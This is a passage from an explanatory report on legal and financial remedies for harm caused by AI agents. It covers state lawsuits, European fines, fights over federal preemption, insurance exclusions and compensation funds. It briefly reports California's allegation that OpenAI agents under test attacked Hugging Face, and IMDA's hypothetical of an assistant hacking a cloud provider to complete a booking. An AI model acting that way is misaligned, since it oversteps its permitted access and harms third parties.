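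Pennsylvania's case against Home365 involved much less money but was closer to the letting example. Home365 manages rented homes and used an AI-based platform to help do so. Tenants blamed the platform for slow repairs, and the state said many had waited for the company to fix water leaks, sewage leaks and structural faults. The company agreed to pay $45,000, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Reaches Settlement with Property Management Company Regarding A.I.-Based Platform*. Of this, $30,000 was restitution for tenants and $15,000 covered costs. Tenants who had already complained would get between $375 and $10,450 each, and others had 90 days to come forward.

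Pennsylvania alleged that Home365 had failed to provide heat, water, timely repairs and safe homes, and had kept deposits it should have returned. That would be illegal whether software or a manager had caused it, so the state didn't have to explain what had gone wrong inside the platform. The terms were lenient, though. If neglecting repairs had saved Home365 more than $45,000, it would still have made money, apart from the cost of changing its practices.

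No state appears to have sued Meta over the recovery tool that gave away Instagram accounts, although many had warned the company about account theft. New York received 73 complaints about takeovers on Meta's platforms in 2019 and 783 in 2023, according to a letter to Meta published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2024). The 41 attorneys general who signed it asked Meta to invest more in preventing takeovers and helping victims. *41 state attorneys general tell Meta to do better* quotes this line from the letter: "We refuse to operate as the customer service representatives of your company." A state that sued now could use the letter to show that Meta knew how attractive these accounts were to thieves. The main obstacle may be scale, since states such as Nebraska and Maine had only a few dozen victims each, so a joint case would make more sense.

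Character.AI, which let people talk to invented characters, went bankrupt in October 2026 and planned to auction its platform along with users' private chats. On 23 November, 42 attorneys general challenged the plan in the bankruptcy court, in the newest joint action over a chatbot's records. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) says the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Under the proposed terms, the buyer wouldn't have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or delete anyone's data on request.

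In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million, subject to court approval. User data will move with the platform, but the company says the accounts and data of users under 18 won't. The users' chats were among the company's assets, and no single user would have had much reason to hire a bankruptcy lawyer over them.

Eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026 over what ChatGPT tells people, accusing the company of harming children and deceiving adults, according to *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026). California's suit of 16 November concerns agents that did not serve customers. They attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*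 alleges that the attack was the foreseeable result of OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models without proper oversight. It adds that the public shouldn't bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments, which is the externality argument.

The case also shows the limits of a state's power to demand documents. California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with published material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

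### Few staff, chosen targets and money that stays with the state

Frazier, who supports attorneys general, concedes that many of their offices have too few staff to enforce the law fully and lack the technical experts to understand new products. Suppose a state has 1,000 companies that each save $40,000 a year by skipping a safeguard, and its attorney general can sue five of them a year. Each company then has a 0.5% chance of being sued each year, so the penalty would have to be $8 million to cancel the saving. A court would be unlikely to impose that on a small landlord.

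States can do more with limited staff by working together. Frazier describes a group of 30 attorneys general who investigated a breach at the insurer Premera Blue Cross and obtained $10 million and stricter security. An attorney general's office could also test AI agents itself, as fair housing charities do. It would have to run such tests to catch discrimination, because relying on complaints favours harms that victims can see, such as sewage in the kitchen.

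Another objection is that attorneys general choose their targets for political reasons. Voters elect most of them, and many later run for higher office. The Missouri Attorney General's *Civil Investigative Demand* (2025), sent to Meta, used a consumer protection law to investigate the company's firearms policies. Answering such a demand can be expensive even if the state never sues.

A court has to find a violation before a company pays a penalty, which protects companies from baseless cases but doesn't help victims whose cases nobody brings. Having 50 state offices run by different political parties helps a little, because one may act when another won't.

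Victims may get nothing even when the state wins. Earnest's $2.5 million went to Massachusetts, and Washington planned to spend most of the Premera money on future enforcement. In November 2026, three states announced a settlement of up to $10 million over a breach of medical data that affected 13.3 million people, according to Law360's *Medical IT Co. Makes Data Breach Deal With Conn., Mich., NJ*. That is at most 75 cents per person, and at that rate the letting company would owe $15,000 for leaking all its tenants' files.

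State settlements can be very large. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over harm to young people on Facebook and Instagram, nearly three years after the states sued, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement With Meta* (2026). Vendors can also face penalties. New York and Connecticut's $2.7 million settlement with a children's health network over a data breach included the network's IT manager, according to Law360's *NY, Conn. Secure $2.7M Deal Over Health Network Data Breach*.

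Penalties deter companies even if victims get nothing, so the lack of compensation is a reason to change where the money goes rather than to abolish penalties. Congress has already done this in consumer finance, where the penalties the CFPB collects go into a fund for victims who can't get full compensation from the company that harmed them. States could do the same and send cheques to everyone in a company's records, instead of only to people who complained.

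### Fines from European regulators

Data protection authorities in Europe can fine a company, inspect it, or order it to stop using data. Under the GDPR, the maximum fine for poor security or a failure to report a breach is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits double for violations of the regulation's basic principles. The money goes to the state, and victims must claim compensation separately.

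Italy has been the most active against chatbots. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and some subscribers' payment details. Soon afterwards, Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. In December 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for failing to report the breach to it, for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis, and for other violations. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. In 2025 the regulator also fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million.

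Italy's temporary ban probably changed OpenAI's practices more than the fine did. Within weeks, OpenAI added privacy notices and a way for users to object to training on their data, because it wanted its Italian users back. The fine took 21 months to impose and was later overturned.

Other cases have moved slowly too. Ireland supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. In November, its Data Protection Commission (2026) announced its final decision on the dating app Tinder, with a fine of €11 million, after an inquiry it had opened in January 2020. A letting company could replace its AI agent several times in those almost seven years. The Data Protection Commission (2026) also opened an inquiry in February into sexualised images of real people, including children, that the chatbot Grok had apparently generated on the social network X, and this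 inquiry might take a similar time.

Regulators sometimes get companies to act without fining them. The UK's ICO warned Snap in October 2023 that it might not have properly assessed the privacy risks of My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat. Snap produced a more thorough assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024. That outcome is sensible if the assessment led to a safer product, though it gives other companies little reason to assess risks thoroughly before a regulator asks.

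### The fight over state AI laws

American companies also complain that state rules are inconsistent. A vendor that sells one AI leasing agent in 50 states may have to provide different notices, records and appeals in each. That costs money, but companies already deal with similar differences. Every state has had its own data breach notice law since 2018, and landlords are used to tenancy laws that vary by state. The objection is stronger for developers, who can't easily train a different model for each state.

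Congress could override, or preempt, state laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI-specific laws, including laws on automated decisions, for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

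The privacy group EPIC has opposed every such move since then. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is true of a president acting alone. An agency's regulation can override a state law, but only if Congress gave the agency that power.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried a narrower version in June 2026. Their draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In return, large developers would have had to plan for serious risks and report dangerous incidents. LawAI says Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support an override.

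The scope of an override matters more to the letting company's tenants than its duration. The 2025 ban would probably have blocked several of the state rules that give rejected applicants an explanation or an appeal. The 2026 draft covered how developers build models, so it would probably have left those rules in place. Neither was likely to stop cases like those against Earnest and Home365, which relied on laws that apply to every business.

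*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes how Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's rules for the most advanced models as the FRONTIER Act in July. By 4 December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it, none of which would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state rules to stay varied after the Democrats' success in the midterm elections, but thinks a federal standard could follow.

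The SAFE AI Act draft matters most here because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Legislators had been moving away from liability. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers liable, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that later state bills focused on transparency instead.

The draft's rule seems to fit IMDA's hypothetical, in which Alice's assistant hacked a cloud provider to book a class, because the provider's other customers would be third parties harmed by something nobody intended. They might recover nothing in negligence. The rule fits a leaked tenancy file less well. If the agent opens the wrong Sarah Evans's file because the search returned only one result, the developer would be paying for the vendor's or landlord's mistake. That could encourage developers to check who uses their models,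 but the company that could most easily fix the search would have less reason to do so. A court would also have to decide whether Sarah counts as a third party when she is the one using the agent.

### Other ways to make companies careful

Most of these bills target developers. Governments have several other tools for companies that deploy agents. Some prevent leaks, some pay victims, and some do both. The table uses the earlier example of the letting company, which would gain £40,000 a year by skipping the £60,000 safeguard.

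| Remedy | When the company would buy the safeguard | What victims receive |
|---|---|---|
| Duty before deployment | If inspectors check one company in ten, when the fine is at least £400,000 | Nothing, but there are fewer victims |
| Incident reporting | When it raises the share of outside harm the company pays for to half | Notice, and evidence for a claim |
| Deletion of a model | When the company would lose a model worth enough to it | Nothing |
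| Tax on data risk | When the safeguard cuts the tax by at least £40,000 | Nothing, unless the tax pays for a fund |
| Compulsory insurance | When the safeguard cuts the premium by at least £40,000 | Compensation, even if the company is bankrupt |
| Compensation fund | When the safeguard cuts the company's contribution by at least £40,000 | Compensation, possibly without proof of fault |

A duty before deployment might require the company to test its agent on tenants who share a name and to limit the agent's access to the logged-in tenant's file. Such a rule can prevent harms that nobody would ever trace, but somebody has to check compliance. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that proposed federal checks on advanced models would be only as strong as the agency's staff and tools, and that liability for severe harm would give the other obligations consequences. The staffing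 problem would be much worse with thousands of landlords to check instead of about five leading AI labs. A short list of cheap, specific tests would be easier to enforce than a general duty to manage risk.

The June draft would have had licensed private auditors check developers' safety plans, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Private auditors could also help check landlords, but a landlord that chooses and pays its own auditor may choose a lenient one.

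Incident reporting makes other remedies more likely. In the earlier example, only half of all leaks came to light, and the company expected to pay for a quarter of the harm to others. If every leak came to light, it would expect to pay for half, and carelessness would cost it £60,000, the same as the safeguard. The duty to report leaks would have to include a duty to look for them.

Reports could also cover near misses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft's definition of a critical safety incident didn't require actual harm, unlike the state laws it was compared with. That rule applied to advanced models, but a similar rule for deployers would cover an agent that opened the wrong tenant's file without disclosing anything in it. Other landlords could then test for the same fault before it hurt anyone.

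The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models built with data they shouldn't have used. In 2021 it ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models trained on users' pictures. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after the chain's system wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. It also made Rite Aid delete the images and the models built from them. Deletion is a suitable remedy against a vendor that secretly trains on customers' phone calls, because it takes away what the vendor gained. It does little against a landlord that rents a model and leaks an address, since the landlord has no model to delete. The company's loss also depends on what the model is worth rather than on how much harm the model did.

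Ben-Shahar suggested taxing data as governments tax pollution. At £4 a year for each of its 20,000 files, the letting company would pay £80,000, which equals the harm it was expected to cause others. But a flat tax on files would be the same with or without the safeguard, so it would encourage the company to delete old tenants' records but not to improve its searches. Taxing the number of files an agent can open in one conversation would work better, because a company could cut its bill by limiting the agent to one file. Someone would still have to check what the agent can actually open, and the tax should be higher for a medical history than for a repair date.

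### Insurers' exclusions and new policies

Insurance lets a company pay a predictable premium instead of facing an unpredictable loss, and gives its victims a better chance of being paid. Cyber insurance often pays for data breaches, and some employers have cover for discrimination claims by staff and job applicants. But insurers have begun to exclude AI, so many firms may have less cover for their AI agents than they believe. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and management policies, which would apply to almost any use of AI.

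Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because they set premiums from past claims and there have been few claims over agents. They also fear many losses at once. A leak that costs one landlord £500,000 is an ordinary claim, but if a vendor's fault caused the same loss at 700 clients, insurers would face claims of £350 million from one event. The theft of Drift's tokens potentially affected roughly that many organisations.

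Other insurers now cover AI failures. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused when an AI system performs worse than expected. Such a policy might pay if a chatbot that used to answer 95% of questions correctly fell to 85%. But a search that has confused people with the same name since launch hasn't got worse, so a company should check whether its policy covers faults present from the start. AIUC, an American start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a security standard and audits.

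Audits matter because insurance can make companies less careful. If an insurer charges every letting company the same premium and pays for all the harm to others, a company still saves £40,000 by skipping a safeguard that costs that much. It will buy the safeguard only if the insurer can verify it and cut the premium by at least £40,000. An insurer that pays for leaks has a direct reason to check, and may be able to do so more often than an underfunded state agency. But it will check only if the audit costs less than the claims it prevents, which may not be true for a company with 30 flats.

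Without a legal requirement, the companies least able to pay victims may also be the least likely to buy insurance. Governments dealt with this problem for cars by making drivers insure against the harm they cause to others. A similar rule for agents could let Sarah or her guarantor claim directly from the letting company's insurer. It could also forbid AI exclusions, which would otherwise make the policy useless to them. The rule could apply only to companies whose agents can open many sensitive records.

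A government might require insurance that nobody wants to sell at a reasonable price. Small landlords, unlike large ones, couldn't absorb the cost and would have to stop using agents. That may be acceptable for an agent with access to everyone's medical notes, but not for one that only answers questions about opening hours. Insurance is also a poor remedy for intentional discrimination, because insurers generally refuse to cover it and some states don't let them.

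### A fund for people nobody else will pay

Even compulsory insurance leaves out some victims. A company may have failed to buy it, or a victim's data may have leaked so many times that nobody can tell which leak led to the fraud. Motor insurance has the same gap, and in the UK an insurer-funded body, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, compensates people hit by uninsured or unidentified drivers. The United States has a fund for people injured by vaccines, financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. Claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

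A fund for data leaks could be cheap for each company. If 1,000 landlords each held 20,000 files and paid 50p per file a year, they would raise £10 million a year, enough to pay £500 to each of 20,000 victims. The fund could help the guarantor even if the landlord, vendor and developer had all taken reasonable care, a case that IMDA's group couldn't agree how to handle. It could also pay a victim of fraud that clearly relied on stolen data, even if the data could have come from any of six companies.

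A compensation fund would still have to decide who had been harmed. Paying everyone whose file was exposed could use up the money on people who never noticed, so the fund might reserve most of it for those who suffered fraud, had to move house or became ill. Victims would need to show which of these had happened to them, but not who was to blame.

A flat contribution also gives companies no reason to take care, because careful companies would help pay for the harm that careless ones cause. The fund should therefore be able to recover its payments from any company it can show was at fault. Unlike Sarah, it could afford to hire an expert to read the agent's logs. Companies would also still have to face penalties, or some would treat their contribution as permission to leak records.

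A fund is better suited to data leaks than to discriminatory refusals. A leak can happen despite everyone's best efforts, and an insurer or fund can spread the cost. But deciding whether a refusal was discriminatory requires examining the company's criteria, so the fund couldn't avoid the question of fault. If it paid anyway, landlords who treat applicants equally would be compensating people whom a competitor had turned away because of their race.
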